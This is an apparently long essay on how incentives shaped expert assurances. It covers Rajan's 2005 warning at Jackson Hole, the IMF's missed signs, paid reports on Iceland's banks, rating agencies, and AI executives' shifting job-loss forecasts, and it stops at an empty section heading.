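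Stoll's essay pointed out that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, that searching it produced a heap of unsorted files, and that reading on a screen was unpleasant. These criticisms were fair in February 1995, but he made the common mistake of assuming that the problems would last. In 2010, when people were sharing the essay again as a joke, Stoll publicly called it a howler.

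## Assurances about new financial products before 2008

American shares lost almost half their value between 2000 and 2002, yet banks kept lending and the recession was mild. Many central bankers partly credited two kinds of financial product that had grown quickly in the 1990s. In securitization, a bank pools thousands of loans, such as mortgages, and sells investors the right to the borrowers' payments. It usually divides the pool into slices, or tranches, that take losses in a fixed order. For example, a $100 million pool might have a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $15 million and a top one of $80 million. If borrowers fail to repay $10 million, the bottom tranche loses everything, the middle one loses a third of its value and the top one loses nothing. The other product, the credit derivative, transfers the risk of default without selling the loan. In the most common type,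 the credit default swap, a bank pays another firm a regular fee, and that firm covers the loss if the borrower defaults.

Supporters argued that these products made banking safer. A bank that keeps all its mortgages in one city may fail when the city's main employer closes. If it has sold them to pension funds and insurers around the world, each buyer loses a little and the bank can go on lending. This works only if banks actually transfer the risk and house prices don't fall everywhere at once. American house prices fell by about a quarter between 2006 and 2012, and many of the worst losses were at banks that were supposed to have spread the risk.

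### The exchange at Jackson Hole

Every August the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City invites central bankers and economists to a meeting in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. At the 2005 meeting, participants looked back on Alan Greenspan's eighteen years as chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. George Kahn, an economist at the Kansas City bank, wrote that participants were "universal in their praise" for Greenspan.

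Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago professor, was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. In *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, Rajan (2005) agreed that modern finance had left the world much better off, but he worried about pay. Bankers in the 1950s and 1960s were extremely cautious because they earned fairly fixed salaries, faced little competition, and knew that depositors might pull out their money if they blundered. Investment fund managers in 2005 earned more when their returns were high. New customers rushed to successful funds, while unhappy customers were slow to leave, so a manager gained more from a good year than he lost from a bad one.

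Investors also compared managers with each other. Rajan argued that this tempted managers to take risks that investors could not see. The easiest to hide are tail risks, which pay well in most years but occasionally cause a disaster. Suppose a fund earns an extra $2 on every $100 in 95 years out of 100 and loses $50 in the other five. On average it loses 60 cents a year. But a manager who takes a fifth of the gains and none of the losses earns an average of 38 cents a year, and the fund has a 77 percent chance of avoiding a disaster for five years.

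Comparing managers with one another also encourages herding, because a manager who buys what everyone else buys can't fall far behind them, even if they are all wrong. In a boom the two temptations reinforce each other, especially if low interest rates lead people to look for better returns.

Rajan thought that banks were still exposed to risk. They could sell ordinary mortgages but often kept the most complicated and volatile part of the risk, and they needed working markets to hedge it. If markets froze, the banks might be unable to supply the cash that had ended earlier panics. He concluded that the probability of a "catastrophic meltdown" was small but possibly greater than before. Among other remedies, he suggested that managers put some of their own wealth into the funds they ran.

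Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor who had commented on a draft of the paper, gave the formal reply. In *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, Kohn (2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which holds that private firms usually protect themselves better than regulators can. He distinguished the risk that individual investors bear from systemic risk, the danger that losses will spread through the whole economy. Investors might well be taking more risk because they had more ways to do so, but Kohn saw no sign that systemic risk had grown. He argued that output and inflation had become steadier over twenty years, and that shares and risky bonds had fallen badly between 2001 and 2003 without cutting off credit. He added that asset prices had not become more volatile, although they would be expected to if managers were herding.

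On pay, Kohn argued that most fund managers work for institutions that plan to stay in business and would not let them chase quick gains or disguise their risks. He thought legislators who tried to regulate pay would probably do harm. For example, a 1993 change to the tax treatment of executive pay had encouraged companies to hand out stock options, which many people blamed for later scandals.

The weakness of this reply is that a fund with a tail risk also looks calm before a disaster. In the example above, a safe fund is certain to have five quiet years and the dangerous one has a 77 percent chance of them, so five quiet years are only 1.3 times as likely if the fund is safe. Twenty quiet years would be better evidence, but the new products had not existed in large amounts for that long. Kohn's stronger point was that Japan, where banks still dominated finance, had suffered the worst financial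 troubles of any industrial economy in the previous fifteen years. He accused Rajan of nostalgia for that kind of system, though Rajan had written that he did not want to return to it.

In the discussion, Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary who was then president of Harvard, objected more sharply. People usually quote him as calling Rajan's premise "Luddite". In the Kansas City Fed's published transcript, he calls it misguided and "slightly lead-eyed", presumably a typist's mishearing of "slightly Luddite". The criticism has grown stronger in later accounts. The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) drops "slightly", and a Minneapolis Fed article says "many" people deemed Rajan's conclusions misguided.

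Summers responded to Rajan's paper by comparing finance with transport. The worst transport accidents are now much worse than in the age of the horse, he said, and people depend on a few hub airports, but almost nobody would call the change a mistake. He accepted Rajan's warning that falling markets can feed on themselves but worried that the paper's tone would encourage bad regulation. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended Rajan against what he called an "unremitting attack".

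Two years later, in August 2007, banks became afraid to lend to each other, much as Rajan had feared. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that people who had relied on lenders' self-interest to protect shareholders, himself included, were in "shocked disbelief". Kohn had relied on the same self-interest in his argument about pay. One crisis cannot show that Rajan's estimate of a small probability was accurate, but he had described how such a crisis would happen, and his critics had denied that the mechanism was a serious danger.

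### What the speakers stood to gain

Kohn had no products to sell, but his standing was at stake. He had spent his career at the Federal Reserve and was defending its policies at a celebration of its chairman, before the White House had chosen a successor. He became vice chairman the following year. He might have given the same speech if he had already retired, because he presented his views as a summary of Greenspan's and thought them well supported.

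Summers had more at stake. As Treasury secretary in 2000, he had backed the law that left most credit derivatives unregulated, so his reputation depended partly on their turning out well. The filmmaker Charles Ferguson later calculated that Summers earned more than $20 million from financial firms between 2001 and 2008. Some of it came from D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund he joined in 2006, after the Jackson Hole meeting, but he was already advising a smaller hedge fund, Taconic Capital, while he was president of Harvard. He seems to have formed his opinions before he earned this money. He told the meeting that he had once briefly favored a tax on financial transactions and had since learned from Greenspan, and he was defending deregulation in government before any hedge fund employed him. But Treasury secretaries can usually expect job offers from Wall Street, so the order of events doesn't rule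 out a financial motive.

Rajan had an incentive to stand out. He told the podcaster Joseph Walker in *Raghuram Rajan* that he had meant to write about the good that finance had done, and then, as an academic, looked for something contrary to say. He remembers telling his wife that the speech would "either make or break me". If nothing had happened, he would have looked foolish, but because he gave no date, nobody could have said exactly when he was wrong. He also risked annoying Greenspan, then the most admired central banker in the world, and recalls that Greenspan was visibly displeased.

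Rajan also remembers two people from private firms telling Greenspan after the speech, "you've got to stop us from taking these risks." If so, they were speaking against their own interest, since tighter rules would have reduced their profits. The account relies on Rajan's memory of a private conversation, which he has reason to remember warmly, but it fits his theory of herding. A firm that avoids risks alone loses customers to its rivals, so it may sincerely want a regulator to restrain them all.

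### What the IMF told its members

The IMF, Rajan's employer, did not follow up his warning. In 2011 its Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the Fund's board, not its management, published a study of what the Fund had said between 2004 and the start of the crisis. In April 2004 the IMF had called the world outlook "among the rosiest" in a decade, and in April 2007 it forecast that growth would "continue to be strong". Its twice-yearly report on financial stability listed many of the dangers that later became real, but in general terms, with no estimate of their size and under cheerful headlines.

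The Fund also praised the United States for its light regulation and recommended American and British methods to other countries. In its reviews, it remarked that German banks were not yet as profitable as foreign ones and that conservative Canadian banks earned lower returns than American ones. A senior official later told the evaluators that the high profits of American and British banks were one of the main warning signs the Fund missed. When American borrowers with poor credit began to default in 2007, the Fund's economists wrote that markets "can and do self-correct".

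Opinion within the Fund was less settled than its publications suggested. In its April 2006 stability report, the IMF (2006) recorded that its directors "concurred" that spreading credit risk had made the financial system "more resilient and stable". But the evaluators found that most staff reviewers, the management and many directors had not been convinced. In 2005 one director had called the favorable outlook "the calm before the storm". The Fund writes summaries of its directors' views to bring out consensus, so readers did not see the dispute.

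Most of the people in charge of the Fund's public message seem to have believed it, which suggests that the gap was not deliberate. The evaluators also read the papers from confidential board briefings, and those largely matched what the Fund said in public. In July 2007, staff were still telling the board that the expansion would remain strong.

Comparing how the Fund treated different countries is a better test of whether its members' interests influenced its advice. The same unit covered Ireland and the United Kingdom, which had similar property booms and similar banks. It warned Ireland about its banks' exposure to an overheated property market but did not warn the United Kingdom. In 2001 the Fund had begun a regular exercise to find the countries most vulnerable to a crisis, but only among emerging economies. Some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments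 of rich countries they were on the list. When the Fund later ran a version for rich countries on data from 2006, it flagged the United States, the United Kingdom and Iceland, whose chamber of commerce had been paying well-known economists for reports on its banks. The staff who built that version already knew which countries had been in trouble, so the result is only limited evidence that the exercise would have identified them before the crisis.

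The United States and other rich countries hold most of the votes at the IMF. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found no sign that the United States had openly pressed the Fund to change its message, although some other large rich countries did. Staff censored themselves instead. One told the evaluators, "you're owned by these governments", and several senior people thought that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career". Nobody was penalized for an assessment that agreed with everyone else's and turned out wrong. This is the kind of herding that Rajan described among fund managers, except that IMF staff were protecting their careers rather than their bonuses.

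The evaluators put more weight on how the staff thought. Most of the staff were macroeconomists with similar training, who believed that markets would discipline banks and that serious crises happened in poorer countries. The evaluators called this groupthink. They also described "intellectual capture", meaning that the staff were in awe of the Federal Reserve and its British counterparts, which had far more economists and better access to banks' data. The Fund's financial specialists and macroeconomists often worked in separate departments and did not share what they knew. When the evaluators asked why Rajan's speech had changed nothing, the most common answer was that colleagues had thought the danger improbable, but some people blamed a dispute over who should lead on financial questions.

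In a published reply to the evaluation, IMF staff accepted that the Fund had failed and agreed with most of the recommendations, but called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation". They argued that most financial experts of every background had missed the crisis, and that the few whom the evaluators praised for foreseeing it were mainly macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, like the Fund's own staff. They also said the Fund had lacked data on which institutions held the risk because supervisors would not share it. They warned that if the Fund were ordered to stress danger, it would issue more false alarms and governments would stop listening.

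The staff were defending their own record, but their point about other experts is strong. If economists with no shareholders to please made the same mistake, much of the Fund's error was ordinary error rather than a result of pressure. Their point about data is weaker. The evaluators noted that the Fund had praised American banks despite the missing data, and that in April 2008 it had estimated losses of up to $1 trillion without any new access. The interviews used as evidence against the Fund probably exaggerate how many economists had doubts and kept quiet, because after a crisis anyone who said nothing can blame pressure from above.

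Rajan, who later ran India's central bank, is more forgiving than the evaluators. He told Walker that warnings of crisis are "a dime a dozen" and that there may be fifteen people predicting disaster at any time, one of whom will be right. A regulator with limited time can't act on every warning.

### Academics with second jobs

The public also looked to university economists, who could appear independent. *Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) examined 19 prominent academics from two groups that proposed financial reforms after the crisis. Fifteen of them had worked for private financial firms, mostly as directors or consultants, and three had cofounded one. The study relied on public sources, which often omit consulting, so the true number may be higher.

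Between 2005 and 2009, 13 of the 15 economists never mentioned these ties in the academic papers that Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein reviewed. Eleven of the 15 had also written for the general press, given interviews or testified to lawmakers, and eight of those never mentioned the ties there. The economist who disclosed most often, a cofounder of a firm, did so in 16 of 33 media appearances. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein did not judge whether each article touched on the interests of the author's firm, so some of the omissions may have been harmless, but readers could not tell which. The economics profession adopted disclosure rules only later.

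Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein scored how much regulation each economist had called for, on a scale up to 100 percent, but concluded that their sample was far too small to show whether ties to financial firms changed what the economists said. The scores do not suggest a large effect. The 15 economists with ties averaged 11 percent for their individual proposals, and the four with no known ties averaged 12 percent. A rival group of economists, SAFER, scored 92 percent. Epstein was one of its coordinators, and he and Carrick-Hagenbarth designed the scale, so that gap may partly reflect what they chose to count.

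The difference between the groups is much larger than the difference that money makes within the first one. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein suggest that graduate school teaches economists to see markets in a certain way, and that universities and journals then reward those who do. If so, financial firms could hire from a profession that already mostly agreed with them, without needing to change anyone's mind.

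### An economist for the estate agents

David Lereah's stake was easier to see. He was chief economist of the National Association of Realtors, the trade association of American estate agents, who earn a commission on each house sale. In 2005 he published a book called *Are You Missing the Real Estate Boom?* The association employed him for his credibility as well as his forecasts. When he left in 2007, its chief executive said that his expertise had strengthened its position as "the most credible source" on housing policy, according to *NAR's Chief Economist Leaves the Association* (2007).

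After leaving the job, Lereah said in Money Magazine's *Confessions of a former real estate bull* (2009) that the association existed to promote housing and that "it was my job to represent their interests". He said his numbers had been in line with most other forecasts, and that the difference was a "positive spin". If he was right about the numbers, incentives biased them only slightly, and he was about as wrong as forecasters with no stake in home sales. The bias was in the wording, which most people remember better than the figures.

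Lereah said that the association's publicists wrote some of his quotations and that he sometimes asked them to tone these down, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by The American Genius, a property news site. The Real Deal's *Economist criticized for glossing over housing bust* (2009) reports his complaint that executives had pressed him for optimistic forecasts and then blamed him when the market fell. By then he was a private consultant who needed new clients to trust him, so he had a reason to blame his former employer.

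Lereah owned a house and several condominiums that lost value, which suggests he was sincere. But he told Time that he had grown concerned about the market in 2006, and in January 2007 he still announced, "It appears we have established a bottom." He may have honestly believed that the worst was over, but the announcement was much more confident than his stated worries would justify, and his employer stood to benefit from it.

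### Ratings that sellers paid for

Few investors could examine the thousands of mortgages behind a security, so they relied on rating agencies, chiefly Moody's and Standard & Poor's. A triple-A rating meant that losses were extremely unlikely. The IMF's 2006 review of the United States described the agencies as "uniquely positioned" to assess such products. But the bank that created a security chose and paid the agency that rated it, and could switch to another agency if it disliked the rating. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006, and later downgraded 83 percent of them.

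The downgrades do not show that the fees were to blame, because the agencies' models also assumed that house prices would not fall nationwide. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie isolated the effect of the fees in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). The agencies originally sold ratings to investors, but Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. Jiang and colleagues compared the ratings that both agencies gave to about 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged the companies, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's ratings of the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap closed.

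Because both agencies rated the same bonds, better bonds cannot explain the change. The rise was also limited to companies that were likely to pay large fees or had weaker credit, where an agency would be most tempted to inflate ratings. These were ordinary corporate bonds, though, and the study did not measure the effect on mortgage securities thirty years later. That effect may well have been larger, since a handful of banks created most of those securities and each could bring an agency a lot of repeat business.

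### Whether the sellers believed it

A homeowner who knew that the mortgage market was about to collapse could have limited the damage by selling. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong checked whether people in the business did so. They picked 400 mid-level securitization managers from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference and looked up their home purchases and sales in public records. For comparison, they did the same for 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts who covered companies unrelated to housing.

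If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold houses or moved to cheaper ones between 2004 and 2006. They were no more likely to sell than the lawyers and analysts, and more likely to buy a second home or trade up to a more expensive one. Their property did worse than that of the comparison groups over the whole period.

The managers' home purchases are good evidence that this group, at least, did not knowingly sell products it expected to fail. Reluctance to uproot their families because of a forecast cannot explain why they bought more than others did. Large bonuses might explain part of the difference, since people with more cash buy more houses, but someone who expected a crash would have had little reason to put the cash into property. The study covers mid-level managers, and some executives or traders may have known more. It also concerns house prices, so a manager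 could have been confident in those and still thought that a particular security was bad.

The result leaves open the possibility that incentives shaped the securitization managers' beliefs. Chen and Gesche's advisers became more likely to pick the risky investment for themselves after a bonus for recommending it, and the managers may have persuaded themselves in the same way. The lawyers and analysts lived through the same boom and read the same news, but were more cautious with their own money. Something about working in securitization, or about the kind of people who went into it, was associated with a more optimistic view of housing.

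Firms also chose which employees to keep. Shortly before the crisis began in 2007, Rajan met a group of risk managers from large banks and noticed that none of them was talking about risk. He told Walker that when he asked one, from a European bank, why not, the man replied, "Anybody who talked about risk is no longer here." One remark at a coffee break is weak evidence about a whole industry. But if banks did remove people who worried about risk, those who remained could have sincerely believed housing was safe when they bought second homes.

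## Paid reports on Iceland's banks, 2006 to 2008

Iceland, a country of about 300,000 people, finished privatizing its banks in 2003. The three largest, Kaupthing, Landsbanki and Glitnir, borrowed heavily abroad and bought businesses across northern Europe. The banking sector's assets grew from about one year's national output at the end of 2000 to eight years' output at the end of 2006. In February 2006 the rating agency Fitch lowered its outlook for Iceland to negative. Lenders became nervous, and the króna and the main share index each fell by about a quarter. The banks recovered, but in October 2008, three weeks after the American bank Lehman Brothers failed, all three collapsed within three days. According to VoxEU's *Iceland's special investigation*, assets worth seven times the country's annual output disappeared.

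Between the 2006 scare and the 2008 collapse, the Iceland Chamber of Commerce, a business association, commissioned two reports from prominent foreign economists. *Lessons from Iceland* (Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir, 2010) describes the chamber as run by people close to the three banks. The banks got about two-thirds of their funding from short-term borrowing, so they needed lenders to keep believing they were sound.

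### Two favorable reports

Frederic Mishkin, a Columbia University economist who had written about the causes of financial crises, produced *Financial Stability in Iceland* in May 2006 with the Icelandic economist Tryggvi Thor Herbertsson. They looked for three common causes of crises: freeing banks from controls while supervising them badly, large government deficits, and careless monetary policy. They found little sign of any and concluded, in a passage quoted by CNN, that "the likelihood of a financial meltdown is very low."

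They were right about the government's finances, which were strong, but wrong about supervision. McCombie and Spreafico (2014), in *Could the Icelandic Banking Collapse of 2008 been Prevented?*, show that the evidence on supervision came largely from international rankings, in which Iceland did well for low corruption and economic freedom. Mishkin and Herbertsson also wrote that the supervisors' assurances about the banks "should be taken at face value". They could have learned from the regulator's annual reports that it had about 35 specialists to supervise the whole financial sector.

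Another piece of evidence was the price of credit default swaps, which insure against default. They cost about 0.35 percent of the sum insured per year, which corresponded to a 7 percent chance of a crisis in a regression. But the price reflected what lenders believed, and the banks' critics said that lenders had misjudged the risk.

Mishkin and Herbertsson mentioned rapid credit growth and the confusing cross-ownership among the banks and their shareholders. They called the banks' dependence on foreign funding the biggest risk to the system, and the banks failed when that funding stopped. They also recommended moving bank supervision into the central bank, which the government did not do.

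The chamber paid Mishkin $124,000, according to CNN, while Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir put the fee at $135,000. Mishkin declared the payment on a disclosure form when he joined the board of the Federal Reserve later in 2006.

In November 2007, when banks in many countries were already finding it hard to borrow, Richard Portes of the London Business School and Friðrik Már Baldursson of Reykjavik University published the second report, *The Internationalisation of Iceland's Financial Sector*. Portes and Baldursson (2007) called the scare of 2006 an "informational crisis" because outsiders' criticism had set it off and no borrower had defaulted. They wrote that the banks had since raised more deposits, borrowed for longer periods and sold most of the shares that tied them together. They added that the banks were more profitable than other Nordic banks and had almost no exposure to risky American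 mortgages.

Portes and Baldursson concluded that lenders were charging the banks too much, and that the industry's expansion was "a remarkable success story that the markets should better acknowledge." They were less positive about the wider economy. In 2006 Iceland spent more abroad than it earned there, leaving a deficit equal to a quarter of national output. One sentence in the report reads, "Down the road awaits currency crisis, debt crisis, or both." That sentence is not in the executive summary, where they wrote that they believed the path of the deficit would "prove sustainable".

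The chamber paid Portes £58,000, according to the official inquiry into the collapse, and paid Baldursson nothing. Baldursson's signature is some evidence that an economist could reach these conclusions without a fee, but nobody can tell what he would have written alone. He may have had other interests at stake, since he lived in Iceland, had chaired government committees and had advised private firms. Offending the country's three dominant banks might have hurt him more than it would have hurt a professor in London. The agreement between Portes and Baldursson is less informative than that between the employers and union leaders who signed the 1966 report on automation, because the two economists did not have opposing interests as those signers did. A chamber employee, Frosti Ólafsson, also worked on the report.

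The chamber put its name on both reports, but people who quoted them could leave the name out. In March 2008 the prime minister, Geir Haarde, told the central bank's annual meeting that "well-known scientists" such as Mishkin and Portes had "thoroughly confirmed" that the banks were sound. By then Mishkin's evidence was out of date. McCombie and Spreafico note that the price of default insurance had passed 5 percent a year in January, a level at which his regression implied that a crisis was certain.

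### The critics and their interests

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, published the gloomiest report of 2006, *Iceland: Geyser Crisis*, in March. The report said that Iceland looked worse on almost every measure than Thailand had before its 1997 crash, and that a financial crisis might accompany a recession in 2007. It was right that the country depended on foreign lenders' willingness to keep lending. But no recession came in 2007, and investors who sold on the report's advice would have seemed wrong for two and a half years.

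Danske Bank may have had an interest of its own, because Icelandic banks were funding Icelandic companies' expansion in Denmark. A rival might be glad to see those banks pay more to borrow. However, Danske's analysts relied mainly on published economic statistics, so readers could check the argument without trusting the bank.

Speculators also stood to gain from alarm. In *What the Icelandic collapse taught us*, Herbertsson recalls stories of investors betting against Icelandic shares and the króna before the scare. Investment banks disagreed. Merrill Lynch warned that the Icelandic banks' problems were only beginning, though it did not expect a crisis that year. Morgan Stanley, by Herbertsson's account, essentially agreed with him and Mishkin, and recommended investing in the banks' capital.

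An IMF mission warned in May 2006 that heavily indebted households, firms and banks were contributing to market turbulence that threatened stability. In July the Fund's staff published a fuller report. Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir write that Haarde and his finance minister had insisted on a milder version, which called the pace of the banks' balance sheet growth "remarkable" instead of "staggering". The report still contained warnings, but Icelandic bankers and politicians preferred to quote its first sentence, which called the country's prospects "enviable".

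Robert Wade, a political economist in London, had given talks in Iceland since the summer of 2005 comparing the country with East Asia before its crisis. Audiences politely dismissed him. On July 2, 2008, he repeated the warning in the Financial Times. Two days later the newspaper printed a reply from Baldursson and Portes, which began "Robert Wade gets Iceland very wrong" and called the Icelandic regulator highly professional.

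Wade had no obvious financial stake, but his reputation stood to gain if he was right. He is also one of the main English-language sources on the history of the dispute, and McCombie and Spreafico rely on his work with Sigurgeirsdottir. His account of the chamber's motives is therefore one side's version, although the inquiry supports many of his facts.

### The report that Landsbanki kept private

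Early in 2008 Landsbanki asked two other economists, Willem Buiter and Anne Sibert, to explain the financial problems of Iceland and its banks and suggest remedies. They delivered their paper in late April. On July 11, a week after Baldursson and Portes's letter appeared, they presented a slightly updated version in Reykjavik to economists from the central bank, the finance ministry, universities and private firms. Their hosts considered the paper too market-sensitive to publish, and Buiter and Sibert agreed to keep it confidential. They published it in October, after the banks had failed, as *The Icelandic banking crisis and what to do about it* (2008).

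Buiter and Sibert argued that Iceland's banks were vulnerable to a run even if their loans were good. Any bank that borrows for short periods and lends for long ones will fail if all its creditors want their money at once. A central bank can usually stop such a run by lending the bank as much as it needs. But about 85 percent of the Icelandic banks' debts were in foreign currencies, which Iceland's central bank could not print, and the banks' assets were almost eleven times the country's annual output. They concluded that Iceland had to adopt the euro or let the banks move most of their foreign business abroad.

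Baldursson and Portes (2013), in *Gambling for resurrection in Iceland*, estimate that on October 3, 2008, Iceland's three main banks needed about €5 billion in emergency funding, when the country's foreign reserves were about €2.6 billion. According to Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir, Portes and Baldursson had taken half a page of their 2007 report to dismiss the question of whether the central bank could rescue the banks.

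An investor who searched for commissioned reports in the summer of 2008 would have found the two that reassured lenders but not Buiter and Sibert's warning, which was private. The public record would have been biased even if all six authors wrote exactly what they believed. Buiter and Sibert cited both of the chamber's reassuring reports as evidence that most knowledgeable economists thought the banks fundamentally sound.

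There was a reasonable case for secrecy, since a public warning that a run could destroy the banks might have started one. A reassuring report carries no such risk, so a client that withholds only what might frighten lenders will publish good news and keep bad news to itself, even if it is trying to act responsibly.

The secrecy hurt people who put savings in the banks. Landsbanki launched its online savings service, Icesave, in the Netherlands in May 2008, soon after receiving the paper. The launch was consistent with Buiter and Sibert's advice, which included raising deposits abroad as an emergency measure. But Dutch savers could not read the paper's explanation of why the bank needed their money so badly.

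McCombie and Spreafico quote draft central bank minutes in which Landsbanki's chief executive put the likelihood of the Icelandic banks surviving at "very, very little". They date his alarm to March 2008 or earlier. Yet in August Landsbanki publicly claimed to have enough liquid assets to cover a year of loan payments. The evidence of deliberate reassurance is therefore much stronger for Landsbanki than for the chamber's economists.

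### Whether the fees explain the mistake

In their 2013 paper, Baldursson and Portes conceded that their praise for the banks had been wrong "in important respects". They said they had relied on audited accounts, the central bank's reports and the regulator's stress tests. Only the parliamentary inquiry, which could demand any document, revealed how much the banks had lent to their own shareholders. By early 2007 firms connected to one businessman had borrowed the equivalent of half the three banks' combined regulatory capital. That autumn the regulator insisted it had such lending under control.

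In *The economist's reply to the "Inside Job"*, Mishkin (2010) defended his report against criticism in Charles Ferguson's 2010 documentary *Inside Job*. He said that when he wrote the report, the banking system was only 40 percent of its final size and Icesave did not yet exist. He also denied hiding his fee, since Ferguson had learned the amount from Mishkin's own disclosure. The film highlighted his curriculum vitae, which for a time listed the report as "Financial Instability in Iceland". Mishkin called this a typing error from 2006, while Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir say the altered title appeared after September 2008. Neither version would show what he believed when he wrote the report.

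These defenses are strong on the quality of the banks' loans, which outsiders could not see, but weaker on the banks' size and foreign debts, which were public. Even at 40 percent of its final size, the banking system was several times larger than the economy that would have to rescue it. Private credit had also nearly doubled as a share of national output between 2002 and 2005, a familiar sign of trouble. Buiter and Sibert wrote that the danger ought to have been clear by 2006, though they wrote this with hindsight, in October 2008.

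Many others also trusted the banks. The Central Bank of Iceland found the financial system "broadly sound" in May 2006, and Fitch gave all three banks an A rating that November. Both had reasons to be lenient, because rating agencies take fees from the companies they rate and a central bank does not want to start a panic. Cambridge University and the British Audit Commission, which oversaw local government finances, had no such reasons but still put money into Icesave. They might have relied on the chamber's reports, though, so their deposits are not fully independent evidence that a careful observer would have trusted the banks.

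Portes was also consistent. He wrote in the Financial Times on October 13, 2008, days after the collapse, that all three banks had been solvent. An expert who has staked a reputation on a client still has reason to defend it after it fails, when a paid advocate has little.

Wade and Sigurgeirsdottir argued in a later article that the chamber's economists either could not recognize a bubble, and so took the money under false pretenses, or ignored the bubble to please their client. But a generally competent economist can still use a method that misses a particular crisis. McCombie and Spreafico, who are very critical of both reports, mostly blame the authors' faith in standard economic indicators and efficient markets, and compare their failure to Greenspan's.

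Buiter and Sibert also wrote for a client with a stake in the answer, Landsbanki, and they gave it bad news. But Landsbanki had asked them for advice, while the chamber wanted something to show lenders. They were also writing in 2008, when it was much easier to be pessimistic about banks. The comparison therefore shows only that writing for an interested client does not guarantee a favorable report.

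The chamber's choice of authors may have mattered more than what it paid them. It could have commissioned a report from Wade, who had been lecturing in Iceland for almost a year when Mishkin's report came out. But a business group trying to calm lenders was unlikely to do that, because it needed economists whose usual methods would make Iceland look safe.

If the fee affected the report, it probably affected the wording. Portes and Baldursson warned of a currency or debt crisis but left the warning out of their summary. They also went beyond assessing the risk by telling markets to appreciate the banks more. But an unpaid economist who admired the banks might have made the same choices, and there is no draft from before the chamber's involvement to compare with the published text.

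## AI companies on job losses, 2025 and 2026

Heads of AI companies are easier to study than the economists who vouched for Iceland's banks, because they often talk about jobs in public and several changed their message between 2025 and 2026.

The best-known warning appeared in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He wanted companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger. He gave the interview after a day on stage promoting new versions of Claude, and he knew that critics called such warnings hype.

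Amodei also suggested a "token tax" of perhaps 3 percent of what AI companies earn when people use their models, and said it was obviously not in his economic interest. Axios wrote that the tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as he expected. Raising $1 trillion at 3 percent would require about $33 trillion of sales, roughly the annual output of the US economy. The tax would cost Anthropic money, but the proposal is less against Amodei's interest than it looks, because Anthropic's rivals would pay the same share and investors would highly value a company with a large part of those sales.

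Some later accounts exaggerated Amodei's warning. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *What is really happening to jobs*, a brief from the Stanford research institute SIEPR, both omit "entry-level" and say he warned about half of white-collar jobs. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) says he warned about all of them. Readers who rely on these versions will think he retreated further than he did.

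### Amodei and Altman in 2026

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that might create a lasting underclass. His tone was different on May 5, when he appeared beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event about financial services. He invoked the Jevons paradox there, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that more efficient steam engines increased coal use because they made coal power cheaper. Amodei suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people might do ten times as much of the remaining 10 percent.

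The argument needs demand to grow as fast as productivity:

workers needed afterwards ÷ workers needed before = growth in demand ÷ growth in output per worker

If AI lets each lawyer handle ten times as many cases and clients bring ten times as many, every lawyer keeps a job. If clients bring only five times as many, half the lawyers are redundant. Amodei immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption". At that speed, demand may not catch up in time.

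In June Amodei again gave a stronger warning, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss, whatever companies did to prevent it. He added in a footnote that the speed of AI might overwhelm the Jevons paradox. He called for wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the losses proved large and permanent, long-term income support, perhaps financed by taxes on "relevant companies". He completely rejected the view of some people in the industry that AI needed better marketing.

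These statements are compatible, since he mentioned both the comforting mechanism and its limit each time, but he changed which one he put first. His forecast also became harder to check. In 2025 he gave a number and a range of years, but "a decent possibility" has neither. Anthropic was equally cautious in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), writing that some displacement might be intrinsic to the technology, "though we cannot say how much".

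Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the head of Commonwealth Bank of Australia on May 26 that OpenAI had been roughly right about the technology but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to have eliminated more entry-level white-collar jobs by then. He did not entirely withdraw his warning about job losses, saying "it still may" happen.

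One reason Altman gave was that he had let an AI answer his messages, then gone back to answering some himself because he cared about the people. One executive's experience is poor evidence about the labor market, and a company trying to save money on customer service may care less about the people it answers than he does.

Altman's reversal was also smaller than it appeared. Rogelberg wrote that Altman and Amodei were both "admitting they were wrong", but Amodei was not. Rogelberg also quoted Altman saying in June 2025 that a lot of jobs would go away but that people would always find new things to do. In February 2026 Altman said some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but Fortune (2026) noted that he still expected more displacement.

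### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

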